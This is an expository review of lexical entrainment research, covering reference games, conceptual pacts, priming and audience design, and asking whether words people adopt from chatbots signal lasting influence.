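# Lexical entrainment between people and language models as a measure of influence

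## How conversation partners come to share words

People who talk with each other tend to start using the same words for the same things. Psycholinguists call this lexical entrainment and have observed it in the laboratory for decades. People now often talk with language models too, through chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some researchers treat the words people pick up from a model as a sign of its influence on them.

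The same object can be called a "mug" or a "cup". Suppose a chatbot always uses "mug", and a user who normally says "cup" starts typing "mug" after a few exchanges. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment built around such a chatbot. The switch may matter little if the user goes back to "cup" as soon as the chat ends, but it may matter more if the user says "mug" to colleagues a week later, or if the new word brings a slightly different idea of the object with it. The choice between "mug" and "cup" is unimportant, but people do care whether a tax is called an "estate tax" or a "death tax".

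### Terms

A referring expression is a word or phrase that a speaker uses to pick out a thing, such as "the mug" or "the one on the left". Lexical entrainment occurs when a speaker adopts a term because a conversation partner used it, even though another term would have served. Two people who both say "giraffe" have not entrained, since English offers no serious alternative, and neither has a user who said "mug" all along. The hard part is establishing that the partner's use caused the adoption, because a transcript shows only the order in which the words appeared.

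Convergence is the broader term for any increase in similarity between two speakers' language, whatever the cause. It covers sentence length and formality as well as vocabulary. Two people who both become terse during a long task converge, even though neither is copying the other.

Influence, in the minimal sense, is a change in a person's wording or thinking that would not have occurred without the model. The change need not be intended or harmful, and even a two-minute switch from "cup" to "mug" counts if the model caused it. Identifying influence requires comparing what the person said with what they would have said if the model had used another word or been absent, and nobody can observe the latter directly.

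Many psycholinguists use "alignment" for what this report calls "convergence". *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), for example, uses it to cover the reuse of an addressee's own words. In AI research, "alignment" means roughly the fit between a model's behaviour and what people want from it. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, call a model misaligned for a group when its output does not match that group's opinions, values or expectations. A chatbot that copies its user's every term could be perfectly aligned in the first sense but badly misaligned in the second, so "convergence" is less likely to be misread.

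### The tangram game

Much of the evidence on entrainment comes from the reference game, in which one partner describes a picture so that the other can pick it out, usually over many rounds with the same pictures. Psychologists devised the method in the 1960s. The best-known version is in *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986).

Eight pairs of Stanford students sat at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each student had the same 12 cards, and each card showed a tangram figure, a black silhouette made from the seven pieces of an old Chinese puzzle. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order, and the other, the matcher, had them shuffled. The director talked the matcher through putting the cards in the target order, and the matcher could answer, ask questions or interrupt. Each pair did six rounds in the same roles, which took about 25 minutes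 in total, and the experimenters reshuffled both sets of cards between rounds.

Tangram figures suit the purpose because they have no established names. In a pilot experiment with pictures of common animals, many directors said "the zebra" from the start. One director first described a tangram figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", shortened this to "the person ice skating that has two arms" in the second round, and said "the ice skater" from the fourth round on. On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, with the steepest drop between the first and second rounds. Matchers asked for more detail on 36 percent of placements at the start and 3 percent at the end.

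Within the first round, the director's descriptions shrank by 4.6 words with each successive card, but in the sixth round they shrank by only 0.4. If they shrank only because fewer cards were left to tell apart, the decrease should have been equally large in every round. By the sixth round the pair had a working name for each figure, so the number of cards left hardly mattered.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the shortening by treating reference as joint work. The speaker presents an expression. The addressee accepts it, often just by letting the conversation go on, or asks for more, or offers a different expression, and the two repeat this until both are satisfied. What they keep low is their combined effort, which can make a clumsy first attempt sensible if the partner is able to mend it cheaply. Earlier experiments by Krauss and Weinheimer fit this account: people who describe the same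 figures repeatedly to a tape recorder, with no listener to respond, shorten their descriptions less. (Later researchers called the resulting agreement a conceptual pact.)

The falling word count, though, is weaker evidence of entrainment in the strict sense than it seems. The directors did most of the describing, and a director who goes from a long phrase to "the ice skater" is shortening his own description. Exchanges where the matcher supplied the term are better evidence. One director described a figure as a person carrying something that looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether this was the guy pointing to the left, the director agreed, and in the next round he called the figure "the guy pointing to the left" instead of using his own description. Such replacements were fairly rare and happened early, occurring on 10 percent of placements in the first round, 5 percent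 in the second and hardly ever after that.

Another check compares real pairs with pseudo-pairs, each made up of two speakers who did the same task but never spoke to each other. Any overlap in a pseudo-pair's wording must come from the pictures and the language the speakers have in common. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) covers both human pairs and pairs of AI agents. In the human data, a measure of shared wording rose from about 0.10 in the first rounds to more than 0.30 by round 30 for real pairs, but stayed close to zero for pseudo-pairs.

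### The maze game

In the tangram game, one person gives all the descriptions. In the maze game that Garrod and Anderson (1987) used in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, both players gave them. The two players sat in separate rooms, each with a screen showing a maze of boxes linked by paths, and each had to move a marker to a goal. Gates blocked some of the paths, and neither player could see where the other was. Whenever one player entered a box marked as a switch on the other's screen, every gate in the other's maze changed, so that closed paths opened and open ones closed. A stuck player therefore had to ask where the partner was and guide them to a switch box that was marked only on the stuck player's screen.

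The 29 pairs of Glasgow students played 56 games and produced 1,396 descriptions of locations. Garrod and Anderson sorted these into four schemes, and a player can use any of the four to describe a given box.

| Scheme | One way to describe the same box | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Path | From the bottom right, go two along and two up | 36.8% |
| Co-ordinate | Third row, fourth column (or a code such as "C4") | 23.4% |
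| Line | Third line from the bottom, third box from the right | 22.5% |
| Figural | Top left corner of the rectangle at the bottom right | 17.3% |

Garrod and Anderson could compare a first game with a second for 20 of the pairs. Both players used the same main scheme in 10 of these pairs in the first game and in 19 in the second. Fewer than a third of pairs would match by chance. Partners also settled on what the words meant within a scheme. Some pairs reserved "row" for horizontal lines of boxes, and others for vertical ones. One pair began to call each of the three arms on the right of their maze a "right indicator" after one player had compared an arm to a car's turn signal.

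Little of this came about through discussion. Pairs explicitly discussed how to describe the maze in only 15 games, mostly after they had already finished a game, and the scheme they agreed on predicted just 59 percent of their later descriptions. Garrod and Anderson propose a simpler rule, which they call output/input co-ordination, in which speakers base each description on the scheme they needed to understand their partner's last one. If both partners do this, they become consistent without planning to.

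If players followed the rule strictly, they would be stuck with their first scheme, because trying to improve it would break the rule. Some pairs avoided this by letting one player lead. In one game, a player who had used "row" for horizontal lines adopted his partner's use of "row" for vertical lines without objecting. The partner queried every description that did not fit his own current scheme, but the first player never queried the partner's descriptions. When the partner later switched to pairs of numbers, the first player followed again, and they used numbers for the remaining 54 descriptions. This is asymmetric entrainment, in which one partner adopts more of the other's terms than the reverse. Garrod and Anderson illustrate it with dialogue from two pairs, which shows that it can happen but gives little indication of how often.

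Their material also shows why counting shared words can mislead. The middle box of a five-by-five grid is "C3" whichever corner the players count from. Two players can therefore agree on that label while labelling the rest of the grid differently, and they will find out only when they come to another box.

### What a language model brings to the conversation

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a language model as reading tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicting the next one. A chatbot produces a reply by making many such predictions in a row, each based on the text so far, which consists of the developer's instructions, the conversation, and the part of the reply already written. Once a user has typed "cup", the word is part of that text, and the model can repeat it in the next sentence and need not have learned anything lasting to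 do so.

A conversation does not change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its predictions. The next conversation usually starts with no record of the last, unless a memory feature has saved something from it or the developer later trains on the transcript. A model can therefore adopt every term a person uses without lasting change, while the person may still be influenced by the conversation after it ends.

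The model has verbal habits that come from training. Developers first train a base model to continue ordinary text. They then show it examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that hired labelers wrote these answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Next, people compare several answers to the same prompt, and training pushes the model towards the kind they chose. This process produces model-preferred words, which a model uses much more often than people do in comparable text. Yakura and colleagues found that the use of "delve", the best-known example, rose in podcast conversations after ChatGPT's release and fell back after mid-2024.

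The leading explanation attributes these words to training on human preferences. To test it, Juzek and Ward had two versions of Meta's Llama model, the base version and one that also had this training, continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020. The second version used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. They then recruited 400 people, mostly in African countries, to stand in for the raters whom AI companies often hire in the Global South, and showed them pairs of abstracts that differed mainly in how many of these words they contained. The participants chose the abstract with more of them 52.4 percent of the time.

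That is a small margin, and Juzek and Ward had to exclude nearly half of their participants for inattention and similar reasons. They argue that a slight preference, repeated over many comparisons, is enough to become a habit of the model. One result doesn't fit this argument well. When the richer version contained "nuanced", the word with the largest jump, raters chose that version only 46.6 percent of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that the word had become conspicuous.

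The habits seem to arise in the training that follows the base model. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave base models and their further-trained counterparts the same human-written openings to continue. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 9.2 percent of the base models' continuations and 98.5 percent of their counterparts'. It is less clear which stage of the later training is responsible. *The One-Word Census* (2026) followed several open models through their training and measured how far their one-word answers lay from the answers common among 105 models. For the largest of the open models, supervised fine-tuning reduced the distance from 5.88 bits to 2.44, and all later training, including preference training, reduced it only to 2.15. This does not refute Juzek and Ward, because one-word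 answers are not running prose, but it makes preference training harder to treat as the sole cause.

The training stages can also affect one another. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a sudden increase in goblins in ChatGPT's metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but two thirds of the goblins. The habit spread to answers without the personality, and the fine-tuning examples for a later model, GPT-5.5, included many texts with goblins. The reward concerned one playful style, not the general taste of human raters, but the case shows how a word that a model picks up from a reward can later appear in training examples.

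### Two readings of a shared word

The user who switched to "mug" may be doing just what the tangram directors and the maze players did. The word was already in use and it worked, so insisting on "cup" would have gained nothing. If this is ordinary coordination, the user would have done the same for a human partner and will drop the word when the conversation ends. *A model of rational interlocutors* cites some support for this reading in work by Blevins, which found that users converge toward one provider's models at about the rate found in text conversations between people. That finding doesn't show whether users keep the word after the conversation.

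Yakura and colleagues favour the other reading, that people "internalize" the lexical choices of language models. If so, people keep using a word after the conversation ends and spread it to others who never spoke to the chatbot, and it may affect how those who adopt it think. Scale matters here, unlike when two students discuss a maze, because one person's unusual word reaches a few acquaintances, whereas a model with a trained preference for "mug" uses it with everyone who asks about crockery.

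If a user types "mug" to coordinate with a chatbot but would otherwise have typed "cup", the chatbot has influenced the user in a minimal sense. The dispute is over whether the effect extends beyond the conversation, and a transcript in which both parties say "mug" is consistent with either answer. Settling it requires knowing which word the user would have chosen without the chatbot and which word the user chooses after the conversation ends.

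## What a conceptual pact commits speakers to

The tangram directors saved effort by shortening their descriptions, so their game cannot show whether speakers feel bound by a term that a partner has accepted. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark ran a better test in *Conceptual pacts and lexical choice in conversation* (1996), using terms longer than the speaker needed. They argue that partners who settle on a term have made a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement on how to conceive of the thing, and that speakers keep to it even when a plainer word would do.

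### Saying more than necessary

*Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) summarises their three experiments. Pairs who could not see each other put picture cards in a matching order, as in the tangram game. The cards of interest showed a shoe, a dog, a car and a fish. In the A trials, each was the only one of its kind, so "the dog" was enough. In the B trials, the set also contained other shoes, dogs, cars and fish, which pushed speakers towards longer descriptions. The C trials used the first set again, so "the dog" was again enough.

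In the first C trial of two experiments, speakers used exactly the same term as in the B trials 46 to 52 percent of the time. If they had chosen words only for the cards in front of them, they should have gone back to "the dog". Brennan and Clark counted "the big red dog with the tongue hanging out" and "the big red dog with the tongue" as different terms, so many of the remaining descriptions were similar to the old ones. Speakers had also referred to an average of 11 other objects between mentions of a target. People in two separate conversations, by contrast, chose the same term for the same object only 10 percent of the time.

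Pairs that had four B trials were also less likely than pairs that had one to go back to using "dog" or "fish" afterwards.

In the third experiment, everyone did four B trials, then four C trials with either the same partner or a newcomer who had never seen the cards. Speakers who kept their partner tended to keep the over-specific terms, while those with a newcomer were more likely to switch to the plain word, some at once and some over the following trials.

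### Why availability is not enough

Brennan calls an explanation "ahistorical" if it treats each choice of words as independent of earlier ones. In the simplest explanation of this kind, a speaker uses the word that comes most easily, as long as it tells the addressee which thing is meant. The speaker would say "the Irish Setter" if the other objects were a beagle and a poodle, but "the dog" if they were a bicycle and a hammer. In the C trials, speakers didn't use "the dog" about half the time, even though it was short, common and sufficient.

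Brennan and Clark accept much of the argument that a word becomes more available with use, and they count how recently and how often a speaker has used a term among the things that shape word choice. Someone who has just said "the Irish Setter" four times may find it quicker than "the dog". But availability alone does not explain the C trials, where speakers who kept their partner used different terms from those who met a newcomer, despite having the same history of use.

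Brennan and Clark therefore add two more factors, provisionality and partner-specificity. Provisionality means that an expression is only a proposal until the addressee accepts it, as in the tangram game. Partner-specificity means that what a speaker has settled with one addressee may not hold for the next.

The experiment does not show how a change of partner affects the terms speakers use. Brennan suggests that the partner may serve as a memory cue, so that a familiar partner brings the old term to mind and a stranger does not. *A model of rational interlocutors* describes a test of this idea by Ahn and Brown-Schmidt. If partners act as memory cues, differences between partners should grow when speakers have to recall the thing they are referring to. They did not, although the task made it easy to remember which partner knew what.

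Brennan also suggests that newcomers push for the plain word themselves. One experienced speaker described a card to a newcomer as "a fish with different colors", and the newcomer said "yeah" before the speaker had finished the phrase. The interruption signalled that "fish" would have been enough, and the pair said "fish" from then on. Here the old term lapsed because the addressee didn't need it, and the speaker need not have associated it with anyone in particular.

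Brennan and Clark also hold that partners agree on a way of seeing an object and that their words only mark it. In their data, "the rainbow fish with the curved back" could shrink to "the rainbow fish" without any change in how the pair saw the card. Pairs whose B-trial term included the word "fish", as in "the rainbow fish", were more likely to end up with "fish" than pairs who had said "the rainbow trout". This fits their view, because dropping "rainbow" keeps the conception, while changing "trout" to "fish" replaces it. The evidence is weaker than that from the change of partner, because pairs who said "the rainbow fish" were already saying "fish", and frequency alone would predict the same result.

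### What listeners expect

Listeners also come to rely on a settled term. Kronmüller and Barr (2015), in *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension*, describe how listeners expect a speaker to keep using the same expression for the same thing and not to use it for anything else. If a speaker who has been saying "the sportscar" switches to "the Ferrari", the listener may start looking for a different car.

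Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, tested whether it matters who abandons an agreed expression. Listeners first worked with one speaker, an assistant of the experimenters, until they had settled on an expression for each object, such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either that speaker or a new one referred to the object, using the old expression or a new one, "the silver pipe". Listeners understood the old expression equally fast from both speakers, but they were slower to look at the object when the original speaker said "the silver pipe" than when the new speaker did. This suggests that they linked the old expression to the speaker as well as to the object, since otherwise the new one should have been equally confusing from anyone.

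Barr and Keysar had come to the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In one of their experiments, listeners rearranged objects on shelves with a live speaker and also heard a recorded speaker through headphones. When the live speaker then named a target, listeners found it about 1,500 milliseconds faster if either speaker had already used that name for it. The difference between the two speakers was only 50 milliseconds, which was not statistically reliable. Barr and Keysar concluded that listeners use an earlier name regardless of who introduced it. But they recorded only when listeners' eyes finally settled on the target, and Kronmüller and Barr point out that this measure can miss an early, short-lived effect.

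To settle the matter, Kronmüller and Barr pooled 10 published eye-tracking experiments. The results agreed better than the dispute suggests:

- When a speaker repeats an old name, listeners benefit more if that same speaker introduced it, and this advantage appears from the earliest moments of comprehension.
- When a speaker drops an old name for a new one, listeners cope better if the speaker had no part in the old name. This advantage, the one Metzing and Brennan had found, appears late.
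- Much of the effect of an earlier name does not depend on the speaker at all.

So the listener seems to hold the original partner to the pact, but only after a first stage in which a familiar name helps no matter who says it. This matters for influence because an effect that does not depend on the speaker could carry over into the listener's next conversation. These experiments track eye movements within a single session, so they cannot show how long the effect lasts.

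How strongly listeners react to a broken pact also depends on what they think the speaker is capable of. *A model of rational interlocutors* reports an experiment in which Wu and colleagues played Mandarin listeners a voice that first gave an object one name and later switched to a less usual synonym, as if switching from "bucket" to "pail". The switch produced a larger N400, a brain response to unexpected words, when the voice was a child's than when it was an adult's. Wu and colleagues suggest that listeners think of children as less flexible in their word choice.

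Researchers still disagree about how early in comprehension people use what they know about their partner. In *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, Barr and colleagues (2025) write that the role of common ground (the knowledge that partners know they share) in real-time comprehension is controversial.

### From "the white coat" to "wearing a tie"

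If a pact concerns a way of seeing, it should also affect how partners describe things they have never named. Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Perspective Alignment in Dialogue*, tested this with Mandarin speakers who took turns with an online partner, describing pictures of people so that the other could click on the right one. The partner described people by their looks and never by their jobs, calling a doctor "the white coat", for example. Participants then described people in new pictures by their looks too, calling a lawyer "wearing a tie". Since "white coat" does not describe a lawyer, participants had adopted something more general than a term.

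They did this more with a child than with an adult, and more with a non-native speaker than with a native one. Zhang and Cai also ran a version with no need to communicate, in which a staged technical fault left the partner unable to hear the participant and with no picture to find. The difference between partners shrank but did not disappear. Zhang and Cai infer that people adapt partly to be understood (a form of audience design, the fitting of words to the addressee) and partly without that aim.

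A more modest reading is that some participants may have reused a convenient sentence pattern without seeing lawyers any differently. The Mandarin for "the white coat" in these studies is literally "person wearing a white coat", and "person wearing a tie" has much the same structure. Even so, a count of shared words would have missed the effect, since the two descriptions may share few words.

A later experiment bears on whether such habits are specific to one partner. In *Overhearers acquire perspective alignment through observational prediction errors*, Zhang and Cai had 88 adults watch someone else play the picture game with a five-year-old, whose part was recorded. This demonstrator adopted the child's perspective on 77.8 percent of trials in one condition and 22.2 percent in the other. Participants guessed what the demonstrator would say, then took a turn with the child themselves, and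 finally played with a new child. Their own convergence on the child's perspective rose from 0.51 at the start to 0.76 if they had watched the more accommodating demonstrator, and fell from 0.59 to 0.24 if they had watched the less accommodating one.

Participants had thus learned how far to go along with a partner, and they applied this to a child they had never met. This was not a pact carrying over, since they had no agreement with the new child. What they learned may apply only to children, since the experiment did not end with an adult partner.

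### Refusing a term

A conceptual pact means little as an agreement unless either speaker can decline it. Brennan describes two ways to do so, drawing on the conversation analyst Gail Jefferson. In an exposed correction, the partner talks about the word itself, for example by asking, "By college, do you mean school?" In an embedded correction, the partner uses a different word while answering. Asked what college Aida attends, the partner replies that the school Aida attends is Williams. The first speaker can then take up "school" or ignore it.

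Brennan and colleagues ran two experiments in which a hidden person controlled the answers of a simulated computer system. Users asked it questions about a small database, by text in one experiment and by speech in the other. The system kept the user's word in a third of its answers, replaced it without comment in another third, and openly queried it before replacing it in the rest.

| At the next opportunity, users adopted the system's word | Text | Speech |
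|---|---|---|
| After an open correction | 94% | 88% |
| After an embedded correction | 37% | 58% |

The embedded corrections are more interesting because the system had plainly understood "college", so users had no practical reason to give it up. Nearly two thirds of the time in text, they did not adopt the new word, which is also a refusal, though a silent one.

Delay reduced adoption but did not end it. When users had to ask about several other things first, the rate across both kinds of correction fell from 72 to 59 percent in text and from 87 to 59 percent in speech. Brennan had reasoned that if users adopted a word only in the next turn, that would point to priming, which automatically makes a word just heard easier to produce. Adoption after a delay suggests that users were also choosing the word on purpose.

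People who adopted a computer system's terms may not have been trying to reach agreement with it. Brennan notes that most computer systems of the time could not negotiate over words, and cites a proposal by Justina Ohaeri that users adopt a system's terms to avoid errors, because they expect it to be inflexible. She therefore calls the result "lexical convergence" and keeps "entrainment" for human partners.

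### A record of what the partners have settled

Bingham (2026), in *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data*, turns the idea of a pact into a formal record for a machine that plays the matcher in the tangram game. Each entry pairs an expression *r* with an object *o*. The record has three parts: Γ for pairs that the matcher treats as settled, Ξ for pairs under negotiation, and Ω for pairs ruled out. When the director says something, the matcher works out *B*, the set of objects that the expression could describe. Put in terms of lists, the rules are roughly these:

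- If *B* contains several objects, the pairs of *r* with each of them go into Ξ. Further descriptions of the same target narrow the candidates to those that fit every description so far.
- If *B* contains one object *o*, the pair (*r*, *o*) goes into Γ. All pairs with *r* leave Ξ, and the pairs of *r* with every other object go into Ω.
- If *B* is empty, the pairs of *r* with every object go into Ω.

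Suppose there are three figures, A, B and C. The director begins with "the lady with the diamond head", which could be A or C, and adds that she has pointy feet, which leaves only A. For the next figure, the director says "the dancer". The matcher doesn't see a dancer and asks whether the director means the kneeling one, which fits only C. The director says yes.

| After | Settled (Γ) | Under negotiation (Ξ) | Ruled out (Ω) |
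|---|---|---|---|
| "The lady" | None | lady = A, lady = C | None |
| "Pointy feet" | lady = A | None | lady = B, lady = C |
| "The dancer" | lady = A | None | lady = B, lady = C; dancer = A, B or C |
| "The kneeling one", accepted | lady = A, kneeling one = C | None | As before, plus kneeling one = A or B |

In the table, "pointy feet" is a detail about the lady and has no entry of its own. In the next round, "the lady" is enough to pick out A. The final step goes beyond Bingham's system, whose matcher never speaks and can only wait for the director to say more. A human matcher can make a counter-proposal, so a record of a real pact would have to include who proposed each term and who accepted it.

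The record leaves out some of what the experiments found. Once "the lady" means A, the rules forbid using it for C, which is one of the two expectations that Kronmüller and Barr describe. But no rule stops the director from giving A a second name, which is what slowed Metzing and Brennan's listeners. Bingham requires a unique name for each figure before the game counts as a success, but the updates don't enforce this. A partner-specific version would also need a separate record for each partner.

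The largest gap is that a settled pair in Bingham's record can never be undone, whereas Brennan describes pacts as flexible agreements that speakers easily abandon. Mistakes are therefore permanent, and they are also likely. From a single description, the system's best guess was right 41.66 percent of the time, and only 29.2 percent once Bingham removed web images that looked too much like the tangram figures. Bingham proposes replacing the fixed rule with probabilities, so that the matcher commits only when the evidence is strong and can revise its choices.

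### Repetition, convention and opinion

A conceptual pact needs a partner's acceptance. Someone who describes a figure to a tape recorder six times may repeat a phrase exactly, but nobody has accepted it. Since acceptance is often silent, a pact and a speaker's private habit can look identical in a transcript. One way to distinguish them, suggested by Brennan and Clark's third experiment, is to give the speaker a new partner and see whether the term changes. Looking for exact repetition can also miss a pact, because speakers may shorten a phrase and still agree on it, as they did with "the rainbow fish with the curved back", which lost half its words.

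A dictionary convention applies more widely than a pact. English speakers can say "dog" to any other English speaker without first agreeing on it, whereas "the shiny cylinder" had special status only between the people who had been using it. Two strangers are unlikely to independently choose "the blueprint" for the same abstract shape, and Kronmüller and Barr note that earlier names have much larger effects for such objects than for ones with everyday names. The boundary between pacts and conventions isn't sharp, however. *A model of rational interlocutors* describes a theory by Hawkins and colleagues in which people start from the meanings they expect everyone to share and adjust them as they learn how each partner talks. On this view, a pact is a convention adjusted for a particular partner.

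A pact is an agreement on how to refer to something, and speakers can make one without sharing an opinion about it. Two people arguing about inheritance may both say "death tax" because one of them said it first and both know which tax it is, yet one of them may still want to raise it. An opponent who dislikes the term can reply with "estate tax", which is an embedded correction, or object openly. One who does neither may simply have thought the word was not worth an interruption. Zhang and Cai's participants described a lawyer by his tie because their partner talked that way, and nothing in the task required them to believe that clothes matter more than professions. Finding out whether an adopted term later changes what people believe requires measuring their beliefs as well as their words.

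## Why speakers take up a partner's words

Speakers may take up a partner's word because it comes to mind more easily once they have heard it, because they expect the partner to understand it, or because they want the partner's goodwill. Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2010), in *Linguistic alignment between people and computers*, point out that all three reasons can apply in one conversation. A user who switches from "cup" to "mug" could have any of these reasons, and which one it is affects how much influence the switch implies. Someone who says "mug" only because a chatbot seems too limited to understand "cup" will presumably say "cup" to the next person.

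### Priming

Hearing "sofa" activates the word in the listener's memory, and the activation takes a while to fade. Each time either partner repeats the word, the activation rises again, so two speakers can make each other increasingly likely to say "sofa".

Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod built a theory of dialogue on this effect in 2004. Their shorter account, *Why is conversation so easy?*, compares the effect to the automatic links between perceiving a behaviour and producing it. In their theory, sharing words makes partners more likely to share sentence structures too, and both help them reach the same understanding of what they are talking about. The process takes little effort because speakers do not have to work out what the partner knows.

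The best evidence comes from sentence structure, which people have little reason to copy on purpose. Levelt and Kelter telephoned Dutch shopkeepers and asked when their shops closed. Those asked "At what time does your shop close?" tended to answer "At five o'clock", while those asked "What time does your shop close?" tended to answer "Five o'clock". Laboratory experiments have found the same kind of copying between sentences that share no content words, and speakers very rarely report noticing it. Children sometimes copy a partner's word even when it harms communication. Garrod and Clark found that pairs of children would both say "square" but mean different things by it.

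Priming alone does not easily explain why people converge more on some partners than on others who say the same thing. In a 2003 experiment that Branigan and colleagues review, participants typed descriptions of pictures for an unseen partner. Some believed the partner was a person and others believed it was a computer, but a program sent everyone scripted descriptions. Participants copied the supposed computer's sentence structure more often than the supposed person's when their picture called for the same verb as the partner's last description, but equally often when it called for a different verb.

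This looks like an automatic effect combined with an effect of speakers' beliefs about their partner. Branigan and colleagues suggest that repeating the verb made participants more aware that they could choose between two structures, so their beliefs about the partner could affect the choice. If so, beliefs should matter even more for words, because the difference between "sofa" and "couch" is easy to notice.

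### Audience design

A speaker who wants to be understood can reuse a word the addressee has just used, because the addressee probably knows it. Bortfeld and Brennan saw this in conversations between native and non-native speakers of English. Native speakers took up "the chair that can go back and forth" for a rocking chair when their partner had shown difficulty understanding. They knew the usual name, so they seem to have given it up to help their partner.

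Experimenters can isolate the effect of beliefs by keeping the partner's behaviour constant and changing only what they tell participants about the partner. Branigan and her colleagues did this in 2004 with objects that had one strongly preferred name, such as "bench", and one acceptable name that people rarely chose, such as "seat". Participants named the object twice, and each time the screen showed that the partner had picked the right picture. The partner then called the object "seat". When participants next named it, they switched to "seat" 67 percent of the time if they believed the partner was a computer and 15 percent of the time if they believed it was a person.

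Pearson and colleagues (2006) told all their participants that they were dealing with a computer and varied only the start-up screen. Half saw "Basic version", a copyright date of 1987 and an invented magazine review that praised the low price and mentioned the limited features. The others saw "Advanced version: Professional edition", the current year and a review that stressed the expense and the sophisticated technology. The program behaved identically for everyone and made no errors. Participants still rated the "advanced" version as more competent, and they adopted more of the "basic" version's words.

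Pearson and colleagues had only 20 participants, but a larger set of experiments supports their finding. *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments with typed and spoken dialogue. Participants took up their partner's words more when they believed the partner was a computer than when they believed it was a person. They also did so more with computers that the experimenters presented as less capable.

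The same thing happens with human partners. *A model of rational interlocutors* describes an experiment by Cai and colleagues (2021) in which native Mandarin speakers played an online naming game with a partner who was really a set of recordings. The experimenters introduced the partner as a native adult, a native child or a non-native adult. Each critical picture had two acceptable names, like "bus" and "coach" in English. Participants later used the partner's name for the picture more often with the child and the non-native adult than with the native adult. Differences in speech rate or in how memorable the recordings were did not explain the result.

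Audience design does not easily explain why people go on adopting a computer's words when they no longer need to. In the 2004 experiment, participants had twice seen the partner understand "bench", so they had no practical reason to give it up. With human partners, evidence of understanding does affect convergence. Pearson and colleagues ran a version with a supposedly native or non-native speaker as the partner. Without feedback, participants converged more with the non-native speaker. When they could see that the partner understood their own word, this difference disappeared.

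Branigan and colleagues conclude that people form a low opinion of a computer at the start and are slow to revise it. Participants may instead have treated the computer's word as the system's official label, as people use a shop's product names when they order from it. In that case, they were following the system's rules rather than making allowances for its weakness.

The evidence for audience design is weaker in less controlled conversation. Bortfeld and Brennan compared pairs of native speakers with pairs of one native and one non-native speaker, and detected no difference in how far partners converged on shared expressions.

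### An agent that always says "sofa"

In *Rapid Lexical Alignment to a Conversational Agent*, Ostrand, Ferreira and Piorkowski tested whether a conversational agent could lead people to use its words. Most of the 120 participants, all students in San Diego, worked with a simulated agent to order supplies for a company. In each of six rounds, the agent ordered eight items by name while the student picked the matching pictures. The student then ordered the same eight items by typing their names. Of the 48 items, 23 had two acceptable names, and the agent always used the less common one, such as "sofa".

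Ostrand and colleagues divided the students into four groups of 30. In three of the groups, the agent responded in a different way when a student typed the more common name, such as "couch". The fourth, a control group, ordered the items without having seen the agent's names for them.

| Agent's response to "couch" | How often students used the agent's word |
|---|---|
| Always understood it | 66.5% |
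| Understood it half the time | 72.2% |
| Never understood it | 76.4% |
| Control group: had not seen the agent's words | 21.7% |

Seeing the agent's word raised its use by about 45 percentage points even when the agent understood both names. Making the word compulsory added only about 10 more points. Students in all three groups adopted the agent's words from the start, and the rate of adoption did not change reliably over the session.

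Ostrand and colleagues infer that people start with low expectations of such agents and adopt their words by default. They doubt that priming was the only cause, because an average of seven other items came between the agent's use of a word and the student's, and because priming should have affected all three groups equally.

The difference between the groups shows that feedback mattered, but feedback accounts for only the last 10 points. Priming, politeness or a wish to use the company's own terms could still have produced much of the other 45. The experiment also cannot show that students adopted the words because the partner was a machine, since no group believed it was working with a person. It does show that a designer can get most users to type "sofa" just by having the agent say it first.

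### Approval and power

Communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles began to develop in the 1970s, explains convergence by the speakers' relationship. People speak more like a partner to win approval or to show that they belong together, and they can speak less like a partner to keep their distance. Convergence does seem to please people. In an experiment by van Baaren and colleagues, waitresses got larger tips when they repeated customers' orders word for word than when they paraphrased them. This shows that convergence can benefit the speaker, but speakers may converge for other reasons.

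If people converge to win approval, they should do so more with partners whose goodwill they need. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*, tested this on about 240,000 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,000 exchanges between lawyers and justices in the US Supreme Court. They looked at eight classes of function words, such as articles, prepositions and quantifiers, and measured turn-level convergence as follows:

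*convergence = P(reply contains the feature, given that the previous turn did) − P(reply contains the feature)*

Suppose a lawyer uses a quantifier such as "few" in 30 percent of all replies to a justice, but in 36 percent of replies to the justice's turns that contain one. The lawyer's convergence on quantifiers is then 6 percentage points. Because the measure compares these replies with the lawyer's own usual rate, two people do not score high just because they both use many quantifiers.

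In the Supreme Court, lawyers matched the justices' language more closely than the justices matched theirs, and they matched the Chief Justice's most closely. Lawyers also matched the language of justices who later voted against their side more closely than that of other justices. These were the justices they most needed to persuade, and they matched the lawyers' language less than sympathetic justices did.

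On Wikipedia, editors converged more toward administrators, who can delete pages and block users, than toward ordinary editors. But administrators also converged more toward other people than ordinary editors did, the opposite of what Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues had predicted. Future administrators already did this before their election, so the community may tend to elect people who converge a lot. After promotion, new administrators converged less than before, and others converged more toward them. Candidates who lost their election converged more afterwards.

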